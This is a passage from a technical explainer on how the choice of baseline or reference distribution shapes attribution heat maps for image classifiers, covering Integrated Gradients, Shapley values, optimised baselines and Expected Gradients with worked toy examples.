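# Choosing reference distributions for local explanations of image classifiers

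## What a reference is and why an explanation depends on it

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Its input is a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, so a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and as a last step converts the logits into probabilities. An explanation usually concerns one class at a time, so we can treat the network as a function $f$ that takes pixel values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns the logit of that class.

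Attribution divides that number among the pixels. Each pixel or region gets a score, positive if it raised the logit and negative if it lowered it, and software typically overlays the scores on the image as a heat map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, did this for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores fell on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on the lesion's boundary. These scores compare the retina with an all-black image, but the heat map doesn't show that.

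### Why an attribution needs something to compare with

The gradient, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the image, measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, and computing it requires no comparison. But it doesn't measure how much each pixel contributes to the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0.

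Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with two investments. Suppose that investing $x_1$ dollars in the first and $x_2$ in the second produces a final capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is the right guide to where an extra dollar should go, since that dollar would return 10 dollars in the second investment and only 1.05 in the first. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 came from the first. This breakdown of the final capital compares the outcome with investing nothing.

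An investment can be zero, but no pixel value means that the pixel is missing. A standard classifier accepts only full images, and Ancona and colleagues point out that a feature can't be removed from a current network without retraining it. Retraining is impractical for images because $d$ pixels have $2^d$ subsets that one might want to keep, and it also produces a different network from the one to be explained. Removing a pixel therefore has to mean giving it another value. Real pixels can have that value too, so a black pixel could stand for a missing one or be part of a black cat.

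The substitute may not be neutral, either. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose predictions shift towards "healthy" when someone masks unimportant regions of a scan, even though the tumour is still visible. The masks themselves change the output, and an attribution method that relies on them will attribute that change to pixels.

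Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogued 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. Some set the missing pixels to zero, some blur them, some fill them with plausible content from a generative model, and some copy in values from other data. The simplest choice is a **baseline**, a single reference image $x'$ with which one compares the image to be explained. More generally, one can use a **reference distribution** $\mathcal{D}$, a probability distribution over images, and average the comparison over images drawn from it. A baseline is the special case in which one image has probability 1.

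### Replacing pixels

There are two main ways to get from a reference to a set of scores. One of them swaps pixels in and out. Choose a set $S$ of pixels to keep, draw an image $R$ from the reference distribution, and copy $R$'s values into every pixel outside $S$. Then run the classifier on the composite and average over many draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big].$$

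Here $x_S$ stands for the kept pixels and $R_{\bar S}$ for the reference's values everywhere else. If $S$ holds all the pixels, $v(S)$ is $f(x)$. If $S$ is empty, it is the expected output on the reference, $\mathbb{E}[f(R)]$. This formula draws the replacement values independently of the kept pixels (marginal replacement), but one can also draw values that are likely given the kept pixels (conditional replacement).

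Occlusion is the most direct use of $v(S)$. The score of pixel $i$ is $f(x)$ minus the value of $v$ when every pixel except $i$ is kept. In practice, people often slide a grey square over the image and record how far the classifier's output falls at each position. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting map depends a good deal on the size of the square. In their example, it focused on the main subject only with the larger squares.

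Occluding pixels one at a time can overcount their effect when they interact. For example, a toy classifier with two pixels and output $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ responds only when both are bright. If we explain the image $(1,1)$ with black (zero) as the replacement, occluding either pixel takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but occluding both pixels lowers the output by only 1.

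Shapley values repair this. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players. Start from a full reference image with none of the original pixels in place. Restore the pixels one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment it appears. Then average over all possible orders. In a formula, the score of pixel $i$ is

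$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the fraction is just the probability that exactly the pixels in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Within any one order the changes telescope, since each step starts where the last one stopped, and so they add up to the final value minus the starting value. The average over orders must add up to the same thing:

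$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)].$$

This property is called **completeness**. It is also known as efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. In the toy classifier, the pixel that comes second gets the full credit of 1. Each pixel comes second half the time, so each scores 1/2.

Shapley proved that his division is the only one with four attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, a player who changes nothing gets zero, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each. This uniqueness, which people often cite as a reason to trust the scores, holds only for a given $v$, and $v$ depends on the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) even say, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, that the many ways to set up $v$ make the uniqueness result meaningless.

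An example from *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the reference can change an explanation. A crude hiring model outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, regardless of anything else. When a man applies, completeness requires that his sex receive the whole of $1 - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$, because nothing else affects the output. With the same model, applicant and formula, his sex gets a score of 0.1 if the reference is the pool of applicants, of whom 90% are men, and 0.5 if the reference makes both sexes equally likely.

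Merrick and Taly also prove that the Shapley values for a reference distribution are the average of the Shapley values computed with each of its images as the only baseline, weighted by each image's probability. An explanation that uses a distribution is therefore a combination of single-baseline explanations.

### Integrating along a path

The other construction changes all the pixels at once, a little at a time. Draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the image is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$; with a black baseline this is a dimmed copy of the original. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up each pixel's gradient along this line and multiplies by how far the pixel travelled:

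$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from first-year calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG scores on the right. Common networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, but these are rare enough along the path that they don't change the integral.

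A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and taking more steps if they don't. This takes much less computation than Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one random order requires 10,000 runs of the network. To use IG with a reference distribution, one averages the scores over baselines drawn from it, as Expected Gradients does with training images, and the averaged scores again add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$.

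IG and Shapley values are more closely related than they look. Sundararajan and Najmi split each pixel's change from baseline to image into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values of this finer game approach IG, provided $f$ is smooth. When whole pixels are the players, the two methods can still give different results. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give 1/2 to each, because restoring either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

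### One product, several baselines

The toy classifier $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is simple enough to work out for every baseline at once. Keep the image at $(1,1)$ and let the baseline be $(a, b)$. The gradient with respect to the first pixel is just the value of the second, which moves from $b$ to 1 along the line and so averages $(1+b)/2$. The first pixel travels a distance of $1 - a$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}.$$

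The two add up to $1 - ab$, as completeness requires.

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Shapley values with the same baselines give exactly the same numbers for this function, so the rows differ only because of their baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the first two rows to show that explanations can disagree and both be correct, because they explain changes from different baselines. From $(0,0)$, both pixels had to brighten before the output could reach 1, so they share the credit. From $(1,0)$, the first pixel was already bright and only the second changed, so the second gets all the credit.

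A near-zero output is not enough to pick out the right row. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's score is near zero, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls much the same condition "basic missingness". But the first three baselines in the table all have an output of exactly zero and satisfy completeness with the same total of 1, and they divide that total in three incompatible ways. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the baseline carry no signal at all, but that is a judgement about images, which no property of $f$ will settle. Averaging doesn't settle the choice either. A reference distribution that picks $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with equal probability yields 1/2 and 1/2, the same scores as the all-black baseline, although neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ yields those scores by itself.

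The same thing happens with models trained on real data. Merrick and Taly explained why a loan model had given one applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with those the model accepted, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These differences are small, but the sampling uncertainty was below 0.001, and a reader who saw only the first set would have concluded that income played no part. Merrick and Taly advise deciding on the question first ("why this score, in contrast to the people who were accepted?") and choosing the reference to match it.

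When the reference is a distribution, the question can be slightly odd because it involves an average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases it as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and notes that there may be no possible input on which the model outputs that average. If half the reference images have a logit of 0 and half have a logit of 10, the comparison is with 5, which may not describe any of them.

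### What there is to choose

*FRInGe* (2026), a recent variant of IG, reports that the usual responses to these issues have been to study how sensitive the scores are to the baseline, or to replace the single baseline with a set or distribution. Choosing a distribution involves more decisions than choosing a single baseline.

A reference can be centred on black, on the average of the training images, or on the image being explained. It also has a width, which is zero for a single baseline, small for faint noise around an image, and large for a whole training set. Its pixels can vary together or independently. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match, and a reference that draws whole photographs preserves this, while one that draws each pixel independently produces static. Suppose the toy classifier's two pixels always matched in the training data. A reference that preserved this would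 produce only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, while one that set each pixel by a separate fair coin toss would half the time produce an image absent from the training data.

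## A single reference image

The usual single reference image is black. Sundararajan and colleagues called it a natural baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and a classifier's score on it is near zero. They thought it might show edges more cleanly than random noise, which also contains no objects. Their reasons for calling black a natural baseline are less reliable than they seem, because many objects are partly black and a classifier's output on a black image can be far from neutral.

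### Pixels that match the baseline

IG multiplies a pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline. If the two values are equal, the pixel scores zero, however large the gradient. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, including those of a black cat.

A toy classifier responds to a dark object on a bright background. Pixel 1 lies on the object, pixel 2 lies on the background, and the output is $f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image $(0,1)$, a black object on white, has an output of 1. Only the background differs between the black baseline $(0,0)$ and the image, so the background scores 1 and the object scores 0. With the white baseline $(1,1)$, only the object differs, so the object scores 1 and the background scores 0. The scores have the same sum in both cases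 because the output on both baselines is 0. A mid-grey baseline gives 3/8 to each pixel, but it would give zero to an object of the same grey. Replacing pixels with their baseline values instead of integrating gradients has the same problem, since replacing a black pixel with a black one changes nothing.

An all-black reference image, with every pixel set to zero, is defensible if black means that information is missing, because a black pixel then has nothing to contribute. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that representing missing information is central to what a baseline is. But this defence fails if black can also mean something else. They give the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar to predict risk. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar would get an attribution score of zero for a patient whose level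 was zero, although that level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues ran their image experiments on Inception V4, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In one example, the IG scores for a killer whale left out its black parts because the baseline was black. A baseline of any other uniform colour has the same problem with objects of that colour, so they also tried baselines that vary from pixel to pixel.

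| Baseline | What counts as absence | Pixels that score close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | Black ones |
| White | Full brightness | White ones |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the training images | Those near that colour |
| Blurred copy of the image | Loss of fine detail | Those in smooth areas |
| One image of random noise | Lack of any pattern | Those that happen to match the noise |
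| Most distant image | The opposite extreme for each pixel | None on account of their colour |

Researchers often use the mean colour as a baseline without noticing. Software commonly subtracts the average of the training data before an image reaches the network, so a "zero" baseline is then the mean colour instead of black. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, used handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from −0.42 to 2.82 after this step. Black was −0.42, and zero was a dark grey about 13% of the way from black to white. Two researchers who both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different images.

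A blurred copy replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ then measures how much a pixel stands out from its surroundings, so edges and texture can score highly while a plain wall scores almost nothing. Using a blurred copy as the reference means assuming that the classifier relies on fine detail. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) found that a blurred baseline did not produce meaningful scores for photographs that were themselves blurred.

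Random noise has no preferred colour or texture, but in any one noise image some pixels will be close to their values in the photograph. Those pixels score near zero by accident, which leaves speckles in the heat map. Averaging over many noise images reduces the speckles.

The most distant image avoids the blind spot. It sets each colour value to 0 or to the maximum, whichever is farther from the original, so every value changes by at least half the available range. Black and white pixels still change twice as much as mid-grey ones. The bigger problem is that this baseline hardly represents a lack of information, because, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge, it contains a lot of information about the photograph. It looks like a harsh negative, with the outlines of the object still visible.

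They did not name a best baseline. The following year, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tried to organize the options in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They call a baseline static if it is the same for every input and dynamic if it varies between inputs. They call it deterministic if running the procedure twice gives the same result, and stochastic if it doesn't. Black is static and the most distant image is dynamic, but both are deterministic.

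Some of Haug and colleagues' other labels are odd. They list uniform noise as dynamic, although its distribution doesn't depend on the input, and the blurred copy as stochastic, although a fixed blur always gives the same result. Their experiments used tabular data, where columns have no natural neighbours, so they averaged the blur over 1,000 random column orders. For images, it may be more useful to ask whether the baseline carries information about the photograph being explained, as blurred copies and the most distant images do but uniform colours don't.

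### How neutral these images are

An image that looks empty to a person can still affect a classifier's output. Tan mentions the extreme case of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, where a black image is maximally informative. One can easily check whether a baseline is neutral for a given model by running the model on it and looking at the output.

*Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) reports the output of VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier, for a black image. If the image favored no class, each of the 1,000 classes would have a probability of 0.001, but "matchstick" had 0.076, "nematode" 0.057 and "digital clock" 0.03. (The paper also gives 0.76 as the top of the range, apparently a typo for 0.076.) These probabilities may be higher because photographs of all three often have dark backgrounds. Most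 other classes had scores near zero.

With only two classes, the departures can be much larger. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones on BARS, a synthetic set of noisy black images that each contain a red or green bar. The network classified every test image correctly. They then recorded the probability of "vertical" that it assigned to several baselines.

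By completeness, the IG scores for the probability of "vertical" add up to the probability on the image minus the probability on the baseline. The last two columns show this sum for bars that the network classifies with complete confidence, giving the image a probability of 1 or 0.

| Baseline | Probability of "vertical" | Sum of scores, vertical bar | Sum of scores, horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|
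| Black | 62% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| White | 100% | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Average training image | 66% | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| Random noise (mean) | 60% | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Image optimised for a neutral output | 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The white baseline can't explain why the network classifies a bar as vertical. The network already classifies the white image as vertical with complete confidence, so the scores for a vertical bar must sum to zero, even though the bar is the only thing in the picture. Schrouff and colleagues describe the average image's output as a tie, but they report it as 66%, which is slightly further from a tie than the black image's output.

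The mean probability for the noise images was 60%, but few were near that value. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, because the network assigned a probability near 0 to some noise images and near 1 to others. With a single noise image as the baseline, the scores for a vertical bar might add up to almost 1 or almost 0, depending on which image was drawn.

BARS also shows that a near-zero score and a neutral output are different requirements. When we want to explain a horizontal bar, the white image meets the first requirement perfectly, because the network gives "horizontal" a probability of 0. But the network's output on that image is about as far from neutral as it can be. With 1,000 classes the conflict mostly disappears, since the neutral probability of 0.001 is itself close to zero.

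Blurred copies can fail the check too. Choi and colleagues point out that many classifiers are trained on blurred or lightly noised images to make them more robust, and that such a classifier may be at least as confident about the blurred copy as about the original.

### Adjusting an image until the output is uniform

If black doesn't produce a neutral output, one can change it until it does. Lerma and Lucas start with a trained classifier and a black image $b_0$, and look for a new baseline $b$ that minimises

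$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_0.$$

The first term measures how far the output on $b$ is from uniform. The measure that worked best was the largest gap between any class's probability and the target of 1/1000. The second term is the mean squared difference between $b$ and $b_0$, which penalizes moving the baseline away from black. With $\lambda$ set to 0.9, the pixels were adjusted by the same gradient-based procedure used to train networks.

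The result still looked black. Its pixel values lay between −5 and 5.25, some of them slightly below the valid range of 0 to 255. The class probabilities now ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036, so the most likely class had 3.6 times the uniform probability, down from 76 times.

Tan drops the starting image from the objective and asks only for the most undecided output. The measure is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{n} p_c \log p_c,$$

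where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ classes are equally likely. The maximum-entropy baseline is the image for which $H$ is largest, and gradient ascent on the pixels finds an approximation to it. The procedure needs nothing but the classifier, and it yields one baseline that serves for every image the classifier is run on.

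Defining the baseline by maximum entropy has a practical advantage when pixel values are shifted. Suppose someone adds a constant to every pixel value and adjusts the network's first layer so that all predictions stay the same. A baseline fixed at zero then represents a different image, so the attributions change. The maximum-entropy baseline shifts with the pixel values, because it is defined only by the network's output.

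Tan's clearest evidence comes from small artificial tables in which only some of the columns determine the label, so the correct explanation is known. Across a range of constant baselines, the one with the highest entropy was close to the one whose IG scores best matched the correct explanation. No correct explanation exists for handwritten digits, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods instead, including IG itself. Agreement with that vote is weaker evidence. Tan's comparison of baselines on real images also favours the new baseline, because it fills in removed pixels with that same baseline.

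Sundararajan and colleagues warned about optimised baselines in 2017. A carefully chosen change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can completely change a classifier's output, producing what is called an adversarial image. One could alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" was zero, then use it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant. The baseline would meet the requirement for a near-zero score, but the attributions could contain traces of the altered photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also ask for a baseline without any signal.

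The baseline Lerma and Lucas computed is adversarial in the sense that an invisible pattern changes the output. It is much less worrying than the microscope because it contains no other object. The pattern also matters only near the start of the IG path. A tenth of the way along, the photograph already contributes up to 25 brightness levels, while the pattern contributes at most about 5, so the rest of the path probably differs little from one that starts at plain black.

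The new baseline was tested on a single photograph, of plectrums (the class "pick"), with a method that integrates gradients at a hidden layer. The heat maps barely changed, which is unsurprising. "Pick" was not among the three most likely classes on the black image, so its probability there was at most 0.03, which left very little to correct. A photograph of a matchstick would have been a better test.

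Tan's baseline is more exposed to the objection because no term in its objective keeps the pixels close to black or to anything recognisable. Tan argues that a trained network has learned the correlations between pixels in its training data, so a baseline derived from the network will reflect them. But adversarial images also come from optimising the input of a trained network. Tan also has a simpler version that gives every pixel the same value and searches for the value that gives the highest entropy. A uniform image can't contain a hidden pattern, though even the best colour may still give an output some way from neutral.

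FRInGe, the recent variant of IG, sets its reference in the space of predicted class probabilities rather than among images, which makes the intended output explicit. But many different images can produce the same probabilities, so choosing the probabilities doesn't by itself determine the pixel values, and the objection about adversarial images applies to whichever image is used.

### Erasing a class or swapping it for another

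Other methods start from the photograph and remove what made the classifier recognise it. The unlearning-based baseline (UNI) of Choi and colleagues requires a classifier with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$ and its class. It begins by making the classifier slightly worse at this image. Training normally adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss $L$, which measures the error on the image. UNI takes one step the other way:

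$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}.$$

The altered classifier is less confident about the class. UNI then searches for a change $\delta$ to the image that has the same effect on the original classifier. Step by step, it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered classifier's output on $x$ and the original classifier's output on $x + \delta$. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. After each step, UNI rescales $\delta$ to a fixed length $\varepsilon$. The final $x + \delta$ is the baseline, and ordinary IG on the original classifier gives the scores.

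The resulting baseline is close to the photograph and makes the classifier less sure of the class, though not necessarily undecided between all classes. Choi and colleagues argue that this leaves only the model's own assumptions, whereas black, blurred and noisy baselines add others about colour, texture and frequency. That seems too strong, because the user still chooses $\varepsilon$ and the size of the unlearning step. Schrouff and colleagues had a similar problem with a baseline that subtracts an adjustable amount of a concept, such as stripes, from a network's hidden layer. Subtracting too little made all the scores small, and subtracting too much made every concept seem relevant.

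UNI's search is also almost identical to a method for making adversarial images. Both move an image a fixed distance in whatever direction changes the output most. Choi and colleagues reply that their baselines visibly erase or cover the features the model uses. They also measured how steadily the classifier's confidence rises from baseline to image, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if confidence never falls. On a ResNet-18 classifier, UNI averaged 0.97 and IG with its standard black baseline averaged 0.69. On ViT-B-16, a transformer, the figures were 0.89 and 0.71.

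This is some evidence that UNI's path is smooth, which makes the integral easier to approximate. It doesn't help much in judging whether the baseline is adversarial, because confidence could also rise steadily along a path from an adversarial image back to the original.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) addresses the problem by requiring the baseline to look real. It aims to answer questions such as "why an apple and not an orange?". With a black baseline, subtracting the attributions for "orange" from those for "apple" changes little, because the score for "orange" stays near zero all the way from black to the apple. The result is nearly the same as the answer to "why an apple?", and it may credit the round shape that both fruits share.

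Their solution is to use an orange as the baseline, and one as similar to the apple as possible. Given an image $x$, a classifier and a target class $t$, they look for the image $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - \tilde x \rVert - \log R(\tilde x) - \log S_t(\tilde x),$$

where $R(\tilde x)$ is the probability that $\tilde x$ is a realistic image and $S_t(\tilde x)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The three terms keep the baseline close to the original, realistic, and in the target class according to the classifier. If the search succeeds, the apple and the orange match in shape and differ in colour. The factor $x_i - x'_i$, which made black objects vanish, is now useful, because it gives zero to pixels that the two images have in common.

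No formula for $R$ exists, so Shih and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They adapt StarGAN, which translates images from one class to another, by replacing the part that checks the class with the classifier they want to explain. The generator's training also penalises differences from the original image and rewards translations that the generator can reverse. Once trained, the generator takes a photograph and a target class and returns the baseline.

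Without the realism term, the easiest way to satisfy the other two terms would usually be an adversarial image, such as an apple with an imperceptible change that makes the classifier output "orange". The discriminator makes this harder but can't rule it out, because it is also a network, and the generator can learn to produce unrealistic images that it accepts. The attributions may also reflect quirks of the generator. If it always changes the background when it turns apples into oranges, background pixels can get scores they wouldn't get from a better translation. Shih and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method, whose results seemed to depend more on the generator that filled in missing regions than on the classifier.

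### Whether the output has to be neutral

The classifier should assign similar probabilities to all classes for the maximum-entropy baseline but a high probability to another class for the GANMEX baseline, so one image cannot meet both goals.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the main argument for choosing a baseline with a near-zero or neutral output. If $f(x')$ is close to zero, the scores add up to approximately $f(x)$, so they can be read as a division of the output without reference to the baseline. The 2025 guidelines in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* also support this choice with their "basic missingness". The white baseline in BARS shows what can go wrong without such a condition, since it made the scores for a vertical bar cancel out.

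*The Neglected Baseline*, a paper from 2026, rejects the requirement that the baseline give a neutral output and instead chooses the baseline to fit the user's question. In BARS, someone who asks why the network answered "vertical" rather than "horizontal" would naturally compare the image with a horizontal bar, for which the network's output is as far from neutral as possible. The scores then add up to 1, the whole difference between the two answers, while a neutral baseline accounts for only half of it.

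A neutral output also leaves the scores undetermined, just as an output of zero did for the toy classifier $x_1 x_2$. Consider the last layer of a two-class network, which computes a probability $\sigma(z)$ from features $a_i$, where $z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$ and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The output is exactly 50% wherever $z = 0$, which with many features is a huge set of possible baselines. For any baseline $a'$ in that set, integrating along the line gives

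$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(a_i - a'_i)\,\frac{\sigma(z) - \tfrac12}{z}.$$

The total is always $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$, but the split depends on $a'$.

One way to break the tie is to choose the neutral point closest to the input. Each feature's share is then $w_i^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$, which follows from a formula that Schrouff and colleagues derive for this case. The shares depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input, which is strange for a method that is supposed to explain individual predictions.

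So a neutral output doesn't settle the attribution, and for some questions it is the wrong requirement. The case for choosing the baseline to fit the question is stronger, provided that the person asking specifies an alternative. Someone who asks only "Why a goldfish?" still needs a default baseline. In that case it makes sense to check the classifier's output on the baseline and publish it with the heat map. The check takes a single run of the network and would have immediately exposed the problem with the white image in BARS.

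## Averaging over real images

Someone who asks only "Why a goldfish?" hasn't named an alternative, so there is no obvious single image to compare with. One can compare the goldfish with many ordinary photographs, usually from the training set, and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random baselines when there is no compelling reason to prefer a particular one.

### Two ways to take the average

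Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, which averages the IG scores over baselines $x'$ drawn from a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

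Taken literally, this requires a separate integral for every training image. Erion and colleagues avoid that by noticing that an integral from 0 to 1 is itself an average, over values of $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both averages can then come from the same random draws:

1. Draw a training image $x'$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit at the blended image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and multiply each pixel's gradient by $x_i - x'_i$.
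3. Repeat this $k$ times and average the results for each pixel.

Each repetition takes one gradient computation, which covers all the pixels at once.

Completeness carries over from IG. For any one reference, the IG scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The logit $f(x)$ is the same for every reference, so averaging gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x) - f(x')\big] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x')\big].$$

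If the "goldfish" logit is 12 on the photograph and averages −1 over the training images, the scores add up to 13.

Sundararajan and Najmi call the counterpart for Shapley values Random Baseline Shapley. It fills in the missing pixels from whole reference images and applies the Shapley formula to the average outputs, so its scores have the same sum. It needs no gradients, so it also works for models such as decision trees, but it takes far more runs of the model. The same averaging works with other attribution methods. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) argue in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that averaging makes the result less likely to be dominated by one unusual baseline.

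### Averaging scores is not averaging images

It may seem simpler to average the training images first and use the result as a single baseline. This generally gives different scores.

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel, whose value $x$ runs from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to +1 (white), and outputs $f(x) = x^2$. The image is mid-grey, and the references are black and white with equal probability. The output is 0 on the image and 1 on either reference. Since there is only one pixel, by completeness its attribution is the whole difference, which is −1 for each reference and therefore −1 on average. But the average of the two references is mid-grey, the same as the image, and with that baseline the pixel's attribution is 0.

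| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of the grey pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (−1) | 1 | −1 |
| White (+1) | 1 | −1 |
| Black or white, averaging the scores | 1 on average | −1 |
| The average image (0) | 0 | 0 |

The score of −1 is informative because being grey lowered the output compared with the references. More generally, for $f(x) = x^2$ the average score is $x^2 - m^2 - \sigma^2$, where $m$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the references. The mean baseline gives $x^2 - m^2$, which leaves out the variance.

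A distribution can remove blindness to one colour because a grey pixel matches a grey baseline but neither of the two references. The earlier toy classifier for a dark object on a bright background shows the same effect. A black baseline gave all the credit to the background and a white one gave it all to the object, so averaging over the two gives 1/2 to each, whereas a mid-grey baseline gave 3/8 to each. Erion and colleagues found that IG with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels in ImageNet photographs with Inception V4, and that Expected Gradients did not have this blind spot.

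They also compared the methods on synthetic tabular datasets, using 18 benchmarks that remove or keep features in order of attribution. On a dataset with correlated features, Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of the 18, usually by about 2%. They report a p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, but this treats the benchmarks as independent, even though all 18 use the same data and are variations on one test.

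### When the average behaves like a uniform baseline

Shih and colleagues, whose GANMEX generates a realistic baseline from another class, doubt that averaging over the training set solves the problem. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so the average photograph often looks like a uniform colour. They conclude that Expected Gradients has the same faults as a uniform baseline.

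The one-pixel example shows that this doesn't follow. Its references average to plain grey, yet the pixel's score is −1 instead of 0. It would follow if the output were $f(x) = x$. The black reference would then give the grey pixel a score of +1 and the white one would give −1, which average to 0, the same score as with the grey baseline. For any linear $f$, averaging the scores gives the same result as using the average image.

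It's possible to separate the part of the score that the objection describes from the rest. Let $g_i$ be the average gradient for pixel $i$ along the line from a reference to the image, and let $m_i$ be the mean of that pixel over the references. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = (x_i - m_i)\,\mathbb{E}[g_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, g_i).$$

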